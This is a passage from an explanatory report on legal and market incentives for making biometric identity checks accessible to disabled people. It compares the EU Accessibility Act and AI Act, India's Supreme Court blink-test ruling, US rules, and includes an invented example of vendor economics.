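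Disclosure would also achieve less for a face check than it did in Idaho, where an expert could read the formula and see what was wrong with it. A modern face recognition model consists of millions of numbers, and an expert can't tell from reading them which faces the model will reject. Lawyers for a rejected applicant would learn more from the vendor's test results and error logs, or from permission to run the software on faces of their choice.

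### Voting machines as a model

The United States already certifies the accessibility of one secret technology, the voting machine. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 requires every polling place in a federal election to have at least one voting system that disabled people can use privately and independently. Manufacturers who want federal certification submit their machines and source code to an accredited laboratory, which examines the code in confidence. The federal Election Assistance Commission publishes test reports without the proprietary details. The commission's 2021 guidelines also require manufacturers to test their machines with voters, including people who are blind, have low vision or have limited dexterity, and to report the results.

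Biometric certification already has most of what is needed to test secret technology for accessibility, including accredited laboratories, sealed software and published results, but it does not require testing with disabled people. Congress could add that requirement for federal purchases, or agencies could write it into their contracts.

The certification system for voting machines has weaknesses that a biometric version might copy. Federal certification is voluntary unless a state requires it, and manufacturers pay the laboratories that test their machines. Certification also can't replace outside testing. In 2007 California commissioned a review of three voting systems that the state had already approved. The accessibility reviewers, Noel Runyan and Jim Tobias, examined and tried out the machines without relying on the source code, and concluded that all three fell substantially short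 of federal accessibility guidelines.

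## What have the European Union and India done?

US law gives biometric vendors few accessibility duties unless they sell to the government or deceive their customers. The European Union has placed duties directly on manufacturers, and India's Supreme Court has ordered regulators to make identity checks work for people who can't see or blink. Both sets of requirements go further than US law, but there is little evidence so far that either has changed what vendors sell.

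### The European Accessibility Act

The European Accessibility Act, formally the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/882* (2019), covers a fixed list of consumer products and services supplied after 28 June 2025. The products include phones, computers, cash machines, payment terminals, and ticket and check-in machines. The services include banking, online shopping, telecommunications and parts of passenger transport. Each member state enforces the act through its own national law.

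The list leaves out many uses of biometrics, such as fingerprint locks on office doors, face checks for job applicants and passport kiosks at the border. Separate purchasing rules require public bodies that buy such equipment to take accessibility into account in their specifications, except in justified cases. Another directive covers public bodies' websites and apps.

The manufacturer has the main duty for products on the list. It must design the product to meet the act's requirements, keep technical records, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. Importers and distributors must check that it has done so. The manufacturer assesses its own product, much as US vendors fill in their own conformance reports for federal buyers. But a European manufacturer must do this whoever its customers are, and a regulator can order an inaccessible product off the market.

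The duty doesn't necessarily apply to the company that writes the biometric software. The act defines a manufacturer as a company that makes a product, or has it made, and markets it under its own name. If a cash machine recognises customers by their palms, the company whose name is on the machine is responsible for it, even if another company supplied the palm-matching software. The manufacturer can insist that its supplier make changes, because it can't lawfully sell the machine without them.

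The bank, as the service provider, is responsible for a selfie check in its app. The European Union expects service providers to meet their obligations even when they subcontract part of the service. A vendor of remote face checks is therefore in much the same position in Europe as in the United States, where its customers are responsible for its product. The closest American equivalent to the manufacturer's duty is Section 255, which covers communications equipment but not cash machines.

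The act has several exceptions. Service businesses with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets don't have to comply. A larger company can argue that a requirement would impose a disproportionate burden, though that argument would be hard for a manufacturer to make about a PIN pad. Countries may also let companies keep using older self-service machines until they wear out, for up to 20 years after they enter service. A cash machine that accepts only fingerprints and went into service in May 2025 could remain in use until 2045.

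### Who enforces the act?

Each EU country chooses the authorities that check products and services and follow up complaints. Consumers and organisations acting for them can also take a company to court or to an administrative body. Penalties differ widely. Germany caps fines at €100,000, while Irish law allows up to 18 months in prison for the most serious offences. According to the act's preamble, penalties should not become an alternative to making products accessible, which could happen if a fine cost less than fixing the product.

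Regulators have been cautious so far. Notes from a meeting of mostly Nordic accessibility specialists, W3C's *Workshop, 5.3 Biometrics in the EN 301 549 standard, 2026-06-03* (2026), record that neither Denmark nor Finland wanted to be the first country to impose fines. Sweden's regulator had sent reports to four companies, including the pharmacy Apotea, but released them uncensored only after one of the specialists formally objected. A French court had dismissed parts of a case under the act. The specialists thought the court had confused the act with older French rules that exempt companies with revenue below €250 million, and they expected an appeal.

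These are second-hand accounts from people who want stronger enforcement, and none of the cases they mention seems to concern biometrics. But a manufacturer deciding how much to spend on accessibility would probably notice that some regulators are waiting for others to act first.

### Does a second biometric count as an alternative?

The act requires every product on its list to "provide an alternative to biometrics identification and control". Its example is a phone that people can unlock with a password if they can't use their hands for the fingerprint reader.

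Engineers are more likely to work from EN 301 549, the European technical standard for accessible technology. Under clause 5.3, a product may not depend on a single bodily trait, such as a fingerprint, to identify users or let them control it. According to notes in a February 2025 draft, the alternative could itself be biometric, for the same reason the US Access Board gave for the exception in provision 403.1.

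*Incomplete requirement for EAA "alternative to biometrics"*, an entry in the issue log of the standards body ETSI, points out that a product can meet the standard and still break the law. A cash machine that accepts a face or a palm but no PIN would be an example. The entry proposed changing clause 5.3 or adding a stricter clause.

The act is more naturally read as requiring a non-biometric alternative, such as the password it gives as an example. In ordinary English, a second biometric is not an alternative to biometrics. This stricter reading would also help people who can use neither of two biometrics, whom 403.1 leaves out. A manufacturer could argue that the act only requires an alternative to whichever biometric the product mainly uses, but that reading is strained.

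The Nordic specialists, who meet under the web standards organisation W3C, spent part of 2026 writing an explanation of the clause. In March they found that the draft of version 4.1.1 could still be read as allowing two biometrics, according to W3C's *Workshop, 5.3 Biometrics in the EN 301 549 standard, 2026-03-18* (2026). They were also unsure what "control" of the technology meant and considered asking the standard's editor. In April they were discussing how much the explanation should cover, according to W3C's *Workshop, 5.3 Biometrics in the EN 301 549 standard, 2026-04-15* (2026). By June they were reorganising it to resemble the guidance for WCAG and considering including suggestions for a future version of the standard. The explanation may help designers but won't bind regulators.

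ETSI published version 4.1.1 of EN 301 549 on 2 September 2026. *EN 301 549 v4.1.1 is final!* (Luken, 2026) lists the main changes, including six new WCAG criteria and revised rules on real-time text. Luken, who works for the accessibility company Deque, doesn't mention biometrics, so the ambiguity in clause 5.3 probably remains.

After publication, the new version will take full legal effect only when the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which Luken expected around 30 November 2026. Regulators must then presume that a product which follows the standard meets the parts of the act that the standard covers. In countries whose laws refer to EN 301 549 without a version number, the new text could become the benchmark before that citation.

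The presumption could let vendors use a drafting problem as a legal defence. Version 4.1.1 has annexes that match its clauses to the act's requirements. If they match clause 5.3 to the rule on biometrics, the maker of the cash machine with no PIN could argue that regulators must presume the machine complies. The Commission could prevent this by excluding clause 5.3 when it cites the standard.

The act has another gap, similar to the one in 403.1. It lists the alternative to biometrics among its requirements for products, but a banking app is part of a service, so a bank could argue that it may make a selfie the only way to open an account through its app. This argument is weaker than a US agency's would be, because the act separately requires a bank's identification methods to be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. A blind customer who gets no spoken guidance could rely on that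 rule. It is less clear that the rule helps a customer who can follow every instruction but whose face the software rejects.

### The AI Act leaves out identity checks

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 could have closed these gaps, because it regulates the companies that develop AI systems. Article 16 requires providers of "high-risk" systems to meet the accessibility requirements of the European Accessibility Act and of the directive on public bodies' websites and apps. A provider that breaches Article 16 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

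But the act's high-risk category for biometrics excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as those that unlock a phone or check a selfie to open a bank account. According to the act's preamble, this is because such one-to-one checks are likely to affect people's rights less than remote identification, which can process the faces of many people without their involvement. That comparison is reasonable when the concern is surveillance, but it leaves out the harm to someone who can't get a bank account because the system doesn't recognise them.

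The biometric products that remain in the high-risk category are:

- remote identification systems, such as cameras that search a crowd for wanted people, where the law allows them
- systems that sort people by sensitive characteristics, such as ethnicity
- systems that infer people's emotions

An accessibility duty adds little for the people these systems examine, because they often don't have to operate anything. It would mainly help disabled police officers or security guards who have to use the software.

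The act also has a high-risk category for border control, which includes systems that identify people but not those that verify travel documents. A kiosk that searches a database for a traveller's fingerprints might qualify, and disabled travellers have to use such kiosks. However, AI components of the EU's existing border databases have until the end of 2030 to comply.

The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for duties on most other high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for biometrics and the other listed uses until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Whichever date applies, Article 16 has had almost no time to influence what vendors build.

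### The blink test in India's Supreme Court

Banks, phone companies and investment firms in India must verify the identity of new customers, a process called "know your customer" or KYC. Pragya Prasun, who survived an acid attack, could not complete a bank's digital check because she could not blink. According to NDTV, staff told her that the central bank's rules required a blink to prove her photograph was live. She had the same problem when she tried to buy a SIM card.

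The bank, ICICI, replied to her only after 25,000 people signed her online petition, Magzter reports. It offered to make an exception, and she eventually got her account. But other survivors would still have faced the same test, so she and several of them went to the Supreme Court.

Amar Jain, a blind lawyer, brought a second case. He objected to selfies without guidance on where to hold the camera, codes that customers had to read off a screen, and one-time passwords that expired after 30 seconds. He also objected to banks rejecting customers if someone prompted them during a video check. Such a rule can stop a fraudster from coaching a victim, but a blind customer may need someone to tell them which way to face.

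According to the Supreme Court of India's judgment in *Pragya Prasun and Others v. Union of India and Others* (2025), the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, told the court that its rules did not require a blink. The telecommunications department and the pensions regulator gave similar answers. The rules called for a "live photograph" or a liveness check and left firms some choice about how to carry it out. The blink test therefore seems to have come from the firms or their software suppliers, though the staff who dealt with Prasun believed the law required it.

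The telecommunications department had also made the problem worse by ending paper-based checks for new phone connections at the start of 2024, which removed the fallback. It restored them for disabled customers that March, after Prasun complained.

On 30 April 2025 the court ruled for the petitioners. It held that digital access is part of the constitutional right to life and issued 20 directions. These matter most for biometrics:

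- The RBI must tell the firms it regulates to accept other proofs of liveness than a blink.
- Firms must have regular audits by certified accessibility professionals, and must include blind people when they test a new app or feature.
- Customers must still be able to use a paper-based check for phone connections.
- A human officer must have the power to override an automated rejection when accessibility problems caused it.
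- Firms should buy or design technology that meets India's national accessibility standards.
- The RBI must monitor whether firms comply.

Other directions deal with helplines, sign language, thumbprints in place of signatures, and a way for customers to reuse a check they have already passed. Reuse could spare a customer who has passed one difficult face check from repeating it at every bank.

### Whom the order binds

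The order binds the ministries and regulators that the petitioners sued, which have to pass it on to banks, phone companies and other firms. None of the directions addresses the vendors. The order will mainly affect vendors through their customers, who should now ask for products that meet the national standards and must test new features with blind people.

The direction on purchasing may achieve less for biometrics than it appears to. India's standard for accessible technology, IS 17802, closely follows EN 301 549, so it probably accepts a second biometric as an alternative too. The direction on testing mentions only blind people, although Prasun's case was about being unable to blink. A bank could test its app with ten blind customers and never find out that the app rejects people with facial paralysis. The human override is likely to help those people most, because it works even if the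 vendor changes nothing.

Simte (2025), a lawyer in New Delhi, points out in *Access Denied?* that the judgment doesn't directly address older people whose irises no longer scan or manual labourers whose fingerprints have worn away. Both groups can lose food rations, pensions and wages from public work schemes. Simte thinks the court's reasoning leaves room for them to bring their own cases.

### What has changed since the judgment

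Within two weeks, the Department of Telecommunications told phone companies to follow the directions, but its *Implementation of Hon'ble Supreme Court Judgment dated 30.04.2025* (2025) added no detail on how. The securities regulator sent a similar instruction to investment firms on 23 May, according to TaxGuru.

The RBI took until 14 August to issue a circular, *Compliance with Hon'ble Supreme Court Order dated April 30, 2025* (Reserve Bank of India, 2025), to banks, lenders, payment companies and others. It changed its KYC rules the same day. Under the new text, the liveness check "shall not result in exclusion of person with special needs" (Reserve Bank of India, 2025). An officer must also properly consider an application before rejecting it, and must record the reasons.

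The liveness rule is stronger in one way than anything in the 508 Standards, because it concerns whether people get through the check. A bank can't satisfy it by adding a second biometric that the customer also can't use. But the RBI placed it in the section on video checks, which trained bank officials carry out, so it may not cover every automated selfie. The rule also doesn't list acceptable alternatives to blinking or specify how a bank should show that its check excludes nobody. If banks record their reasons for rejecting people, an inspector could at least look for cases like Prasun's.

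The same changes expressly recognised face authentication through Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity system, as a way to verify customers. In November 2026 Jain returned to the Supreme Court, arguing that many people with little or no sight still could not complete Aadhaar face authentication without help. *SC warns Centre, UIDAI of contempt over lack of accessible Aadhaar authentication* (Mohanty, 2026) reports that on 16 November the court warned the government and the Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs Aadhaar, that they risked contempt proceedings unless they gave the court a detailed response and a fixed timetable for an accessible system.

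The authority developed its face authentication in-house, so it can't blame a vendor for the delay. More than 18 months after the judgment, Jain told the court there was still no workable solution. One reason may be that the court closed both original cases when it issued its directions, without requiring anyone to report back. Jain had to file a new application to bring the matter back to court.

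India's general accessibility rules are also late. In November 2024 the Supreme Court gave the government three months to write mandatory rules under the country's disability law. In July 2026 the court was still asking the government to consider suggestions for improving them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Tells Centre to Plug Gaps in Disability Accessibility Rules* (2026).

Fraud may now push banks towards stricter checks. In the first eight months of 2026, Indians filed 21,928 complaints about "digital arrest" scams, in which criminals pose as police on video calls and demand money. Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court seeks bank liability for digital arrest fraud losses* (2026) reports that the RBI was expected to issue revised KYC rules by 30 November, and that the Supreme Court wanted to see the draft first. If banks become liable for victims' losses, they will have more reason to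 reject any customer whose identity seems doubtful. This will make the exclusion rule more important, as well as the requirement for an officer to record why the bank turned someone away.

There seem to be no public figures on how many Indian banks have replaced the blink test or how often their staff override a rejection.

### How the three systems compare

| Law | Who owes the duty | Who checks | What a breach can cost |
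|---|---|---|---|
| European Accessibility Act | Manufacturers, importers and distributors of listed products; service providers | National regulators | Repairs, withdrawal from sale, fines that vary by country |
| EU AI Act, Article 16 | Developers of high-risk systems, which exclude one-to-one identity checks | National regulators | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| India's Supreme Court order | Ministries and regulators, and through them banks and other firms | Regulators; the court, if someone returns to it | Contempt proceedings; penalties from the RBI for banks |
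| US disability law | Mostly the agencies, employers and businesses that use the product | Federal agencies; courts, when disabled people sue | Court orders and legal fees, sometimes damages |

India's disability statute also has fines of its own, but a first offence costs at most 10,000 rupees, a little over $100.

The European approach has the best chance of fixing a product for everyone, because a regulator that finds a faulty cash machine can act once against its manufacturer instead of against each bank that bought it. An American plaintiff usually has to sue one deployer at a time, but doesn't need a regulator's permission to start and in California can also claim damages. European consumers can go to court too, though the setback in France suggests that judges are still getting used to the act.

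India's court moved faster than the EU or the United States usually does. Prasun won about a year after filing her petition, whereas EU countries had six years to prepare for the European Accessibility Act, and the US Justice Department took 14 years to adopt its web rule for governments. The court could also order remedies that no statute spelled out, such as the human override. However, it has no staff to inspect banks' apps and has to rely on the regulators Prasun sued.

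If a bank rejects a customer who can't blink, an American could sue the bank for a court order, a German could complain to the regulator, and an Indian could ask for a human officer to review the rejection. The Indian option is probably the quickest if the bank follows the order requiring human review. Customers in all three countries would normally have no claim against the vendor that decided to require a blink.

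## Do the rules give vendors a reason to build better products?

People rejected by a face check can seldom sue the vendor, so whether the vendor improves the product depends largely on how that would affect sales. US rules give vendors some reason to make instructions and buttons accessible, because buyers ask about those, but almost no reason to make the software accept more disabled people's faces or fingerprints.

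### The case for regulating from inside the market

In their position statement on disability and biometrics, Mankoff and colleagues conclude that only "regulation and control" that exist "within the for-profit system" can fully solve the problems they describe. They don't set out the argument formally, but it seems to go like this:

1. Companies develop biometrics as proprietary products, so disabled people have no control over how they work.
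2. A company that makes a separate accessible version will let it fall behind, because it has no economic incentive to keep the two versions equal.
3. Therefore products will improve only if regulators change what companies find profitable.

The first premise draws on *Disability, Bias, and AI*, in which Whittaker, Alper and colleagues (2019) wrote that only about five US companies could then create AI at scale. The biometrics market is less concentrated, with 17 companies bidding for the Login.gov agreement alone. But competition does little for people claiming benefits, because the deployer chooses the vendor. It does more for phone owners, who can buy a different phone. Ending the secrecy would not give claimants much control either, since, according to Whittaker and colleagues, inspecting an algorithm often fails to show whether it is biased. The premise is therefore right about people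 who have to use a system someone else chose, though secrecy is only part of the reason.

Mankoff and colleagues support the second premise with earlier research on digital accessibility, but they give no example of a biometric product that decayed in this way. The mechanism is plausible, because somebody has to pay to repeat the accessibility work with every update. Whittaker and colleagues describe a related pattern, in which a company develops a technology for disabled people and then abandons them for a larger market. The Social Security terminal whose option for blind users changed nothing may have been neglected, or it may have had an ordinary fault. The claim that vendors have "no economic incentive" is too strong, because some advertise accessibility to win customers.

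The conclusion also depends on there being no workable alternative, such as having a public body build the system. India's identity authority built its own face authentication, with no vendor profits at stake, but blind people were still struggling with it in November 2026. An organisation that has no competitors and faces no penalty can neglect disabled users whether or not it makes a profit, so public developers may need regulation too.

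Mankoff and colleagues also propose that nobody should deploy an algorithm that puts part of the population at risk. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly every biometric system, since each fails somebody. A more practical version would limit how often a system may fail disabled people.

### What a fallback rule rewards

A rule requiring a non-biometric fallback helps people immediately, including those no biometric will ever recognise. But a deployer can comply by adding a PIN pad or a staffed desk, without asking the vendor to change anything. For instance, DOT's airport kiosk rule allows a PIN as the alternative, so it gave kiosk makers no new reason to improve their existing biometrics.

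A good fallback can also make a fault harder to notice. The British government has an app for proving identity online, described in Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK ID Check app* (2024). Its face check includes a screen with flashing lights, which can harm people with epilepsy or balance disorders. The team tested the screens with more than 100 people. It found no significant drop in the number of people continuing past that point, because they could still prove their identity another way. That is a good result for users, but a manager who looked only at this figure would see no reason to find a check without flashing lights.

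How much a fallback weakens the incentive depends on what it costs the deployer. A PIN costs almost nothing, so the deployer has little reason to care how many people need one. A video call or a visit to a counter costs money every time, which gives the deployer a reason to prefer a vendor whose system rejects fewer people. But the deployer can also save money by making the fallback slower or harder to find, which leads people to give up.

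### One fix under three rules

In an invented example, a vendor charges public agencies $1 for each person whose face it checks, whether or not the person passes. It checks 5 million people a year, and 30% of its revenue is profit. Of the people checked, 100,000 (2%) have a facial difference, and the software rejects 30% of this group.

The vendor could spend $1.2 million to retrain the software, loosen its capture rules and test the result with disabled people. The fix would cut rejections in this group to 3% and let 27,000 more people through each year. The vendor expects to sell the improved version for five years.

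Without a rule, the fix earns the vendor nothing, because the agencies pay the same whether or not the vendor makes it. If they paid only for successful checks, as the IRS does, the fix would bring in $27,000 a year, or $135,000 over five years, which is about a ninth of its cost.

Under a fallback rule, the agencies add a PIN or a counter and keep buying the same product. If each counter visit costs an agency $10, fixing the product would save the agencies $1.35 million over five years, slightly more than the fix costs. But to cover its cost, the vendor would have to capture almost 90% of that saving through higher prices, charged to agencies that may not know why people are failing. If the fallback is a PIN that costs ten cents per use, the saving falls to $13,500.

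Now suppose that some agencies refuse to buy any face check that rejects more than 10% of people with facial differences, and test for this before they sign. If these agencies account for 40% of the vendor's sales, the profit it would lose over five years without the fix is:

0.40 × $5 million × 30% × 5 = $3 million

| Rule | Most the vendor could gain from the $1.2 million fix |
|---|---|
| No rule | Nothing, or $135,000 if agencies pay only for successes |
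| Fallback rule, with a PIN | $13,500 |
| Fallback rule, with a staffed counter | $1.35 million, if agencies hand over everything they save |
| Maximum failure rate, tested before purchase | $3 million |

Only the maximum failure rate gives this vendor a clear reason to pay for the fix. Different numbers could change this result, but the fix would be worthwhile even if the agencies with a limit made up only 16% of sales. Enforcement matters more, because the vendor would do better to skip the fix if only 30% of those agencies ran the test. At that rate, which is the share of federal agencies that almost always check what vendors deliver, the expected loss would fall to $900,000.

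Banks have more reason than agencies to care about rejections, because a rejected applicant may take their money elsewhere, while an agency may spend less when claimants give up. A vendor that sells mainly to banks could therefore find it worthwhile to fix its product without any rule, provided the banks notice which applicants they are losing.

The vendor could meet a maximum failure rate by loosening the match threshold for everyone, which would admit more impostors, so buyers would have to limit false matches as well. The vendor might also improve the product only for the conditions that buyers test. The improved check would still reject 3,000 people with facial differences a year, and they would need a fallback.

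### What vendors have done voluntarily

Every iPhone accepts a passcode, which is enough to satisfy a fallback rule, but Apple also provides Face ID settings for people who can't move their heads or look at the screen. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27, if the owner switches on VoiceOver, the phone's screen reader, during the first setup, Face ID by default doesn't require them to look at the screen. The phone can also vibrate when it recognises the owner. The University of Washington's *iPhone X and Accessibility* found the setup reasonably accessible to blind people, because VoiceOver coached them with prompts such as "Move iPhone a little higher".

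Apple already listed the head-movement and attention settings in its guide for iOS 12, which came out in 2018, so they have lasted about eight years. They are options within the main product, the design Mankoff and colleagues recommend to keep accessible features from falling behind.

It is hard to know what prompted Apple to add them. At a meeting in 2014, a shareholder group asked its chief executive, Tim Cook, to commit to doing only what was profitable. Fortune's *Apple's Tim Cook picks a fight with climate change deniers* (2014) reports that he answered angrily that when Apple makes devices accessible to blind people, "I don't consider the bloody ROI" (return on investment). He said this three years before Face ID, and a chief executive has obvious reasons to say such things in public. Apple was also subject to the accessibility laws for communications equipment. It may also have had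 a simple commercial reason, since the person who buys an iPhone usually has to unlock it, while the officials who buy a face check for a benefits agency rarely have to pass it themselves.

Some vendors that sell to organisations have also removed a barrier. iProov (2025) describes a liveness check in which users only have to line up their face with the device, without turning their head or reading out numbers. This should help many people who can't blink or move on command. It is also quicker for everyone else, so the vendor has a commercial reason to offer it. But it may create other barriers. Che describes iProov's method as based on colour, and light from a screen could be a problem for some people with epilepsy, depending on how it flashes.

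iProov is fairly open about its motives. It says that governments and large companies need accessible services, that people drop out of a process they can't use, and that following WCAG helps its customers defend themselves against lawsuits. It also claimed in August 2025 that most of its competitors did not meet the standards it did. Six months later another vendor, Entrust, obtained a certificate that its identity-checking software met WCAG 2.2 at level AA, after tests by people with a wide range of disabilities. Entrust cites British public-sector rules and Section 508. IDEMIA publicised its WCAG improvements in the same announcement as its place in the Login.gov agreement, as Biometric Update reported.

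This is decent evidence that purchasing rules influence vendors, though the vendors would presumably have made some of these changes anyway. It also suggests that vendors concentrate on what the rules measure. All three advertise conformance with WCAG, which covers the interface. iProov also says that people can use its product whatever their face shape, but its certificate doesn't cover this. If large buyers asked for failure rates among people with facial differences as routinely as they ask about WCAG, vendors would probably advertise those too.

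### Compliance costs and small suppliers

The main economic estimate for US accessibility standards doesn't clearly support stricter rules. When the U.S. Access Board revised its standards in 2017, it expected them to cost $182.4 million a year, mostly for federal agencies, and to bring measurable benefits of $72.4 million a year. The benefits exceeded the costs only in its most favourable scenario. The Board still judged the rules worthwhile because it expected other benefits that it could not measure in dollars, such as dignity, independence and fairness.

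These figures have little bearing on biometrics. The measured benefits were more productive federal employees, time saved on government websites and fewer phone calls to agencies. The Board counted people with several kinds of disability as beneficiaries, but not people with facial differences. It also could not estimate what new hardware requirements would cost makers of communications equipment. It had asked for information in 2010, 2011 and 2015 without success, so industry complaints about cost are hard to judge.

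The Board estimated the cost to small makers of communications equipment at 0.03 to 0.07% of annual receipts. But this covered only accessible manuals and websites, which cost far less than retraining face recognition software. Such a fix also costs about the same for a small company as for a large one. A vendor a tenth the size of the one in the example would earn only $750,000 in profit over five years, so it would not pay $1.2 million for the fix even if every customer demanded it. It would have to leave the market or find a cheaper way to comply.

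A maximum failure rate could reduce the number of vendors and leave deployers with less choice. Exempting small companies would avoid this, but being locked out of a benefit harms a person just as much when the vendor is small. It would make more sense for the government to pay for some of the testing and to fund a shared collection of images from disabled volunteers, which small vendors could use under supervision. Vendors that sell abroad may also save money if countries adopt similar standards, because they could make one product for every market.

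### When the fallback is less secure

Deployers have good reason to be wary of fallbacks, because impostors will choose the easiest way in. A strong face check adds little protection if anyone can avoid it by phoning a call centre and giving a date of birth.

Disabled people bear much of this risk. Mankoff and colleagues note that many can get access only by accepting weaker security, and mention someone who had to ask a stranger to "forge" a signature at a grocery store because the tablet was out of reach. Apple's settings involve a milder version of this trade-off. In 2017 its software chief, Craig Federighi, acknowledged that Face ID is less secure when it doesn't check that the owner is looking, according to the Apple news site 9to5Mac. Someone might then unlock the phone by holding it up to the sleeping owner's face.

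A deployer can make a fallback more secure by having trained staff examine documents in person. In the invented example, the original software rejects 30,000 people with facial differences. At $10 a visit, examining their documents would cost $300,000 a year, compared with $30,000 after the fix. A better biometric would make a secure fallback more affordable.

### Would a fairer system still leave people powerless?

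Bennett and Keyes (2019), in *What is the Point of Fairness?*, doubt that making AI work equally well for disabled people is the right goal. Researchers usually call a system fair if two people who differ only in disability get the same result. If the results differ, the usual remedy is more representative data or better handling of unusual cases. Bennett and Keyes think this is better than doing nothing, but object that it leaves the same people in charge. The approach also depends on clear categories and tends to address one kind of disadvantage at a time, although many people face several at once.

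One of their examples is software that diagnoses autism from a child's face and behaviour. Better data might help it recognise more autistic girls, whom doctors often miss. But the software would still give more authority to the people who make diagnoses, and an early diagnosis can do harm. Their other example is software that describes the world to blind people. Even if it worked equally well for everyone, it would shift some judgements from the user to an expensive commercial product, and could make surveillance technology seem more acceptable.

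The objection also applies to identity checks, though neither example is one. A face check that accepted every disabled person would still let a bank or an agency require customers to provide an image of their face. The objection is strongest for home care, where disability organisations opposed the tracking itself and better voice recognition would not have satisfied them. It is weaker for unlocking a phone, because the owner can use a passcode instead. Even if an agency keeps all its power, someone who needs a benefit payment this week would gain a great deal from a check that works.

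Bennett and Keyes's argument also makes fallbacks look more valuable than they do when we consider only vendors' incentives. A PIN or a staffed desk may reduce the pressure on a vendor to improve its biometric, but if anyone can choose it, people can refuse to give a biometric at all. Provision 403.1 accepts a second biometric as a fallback, but that doesn't let people refuse biometrics altogether.
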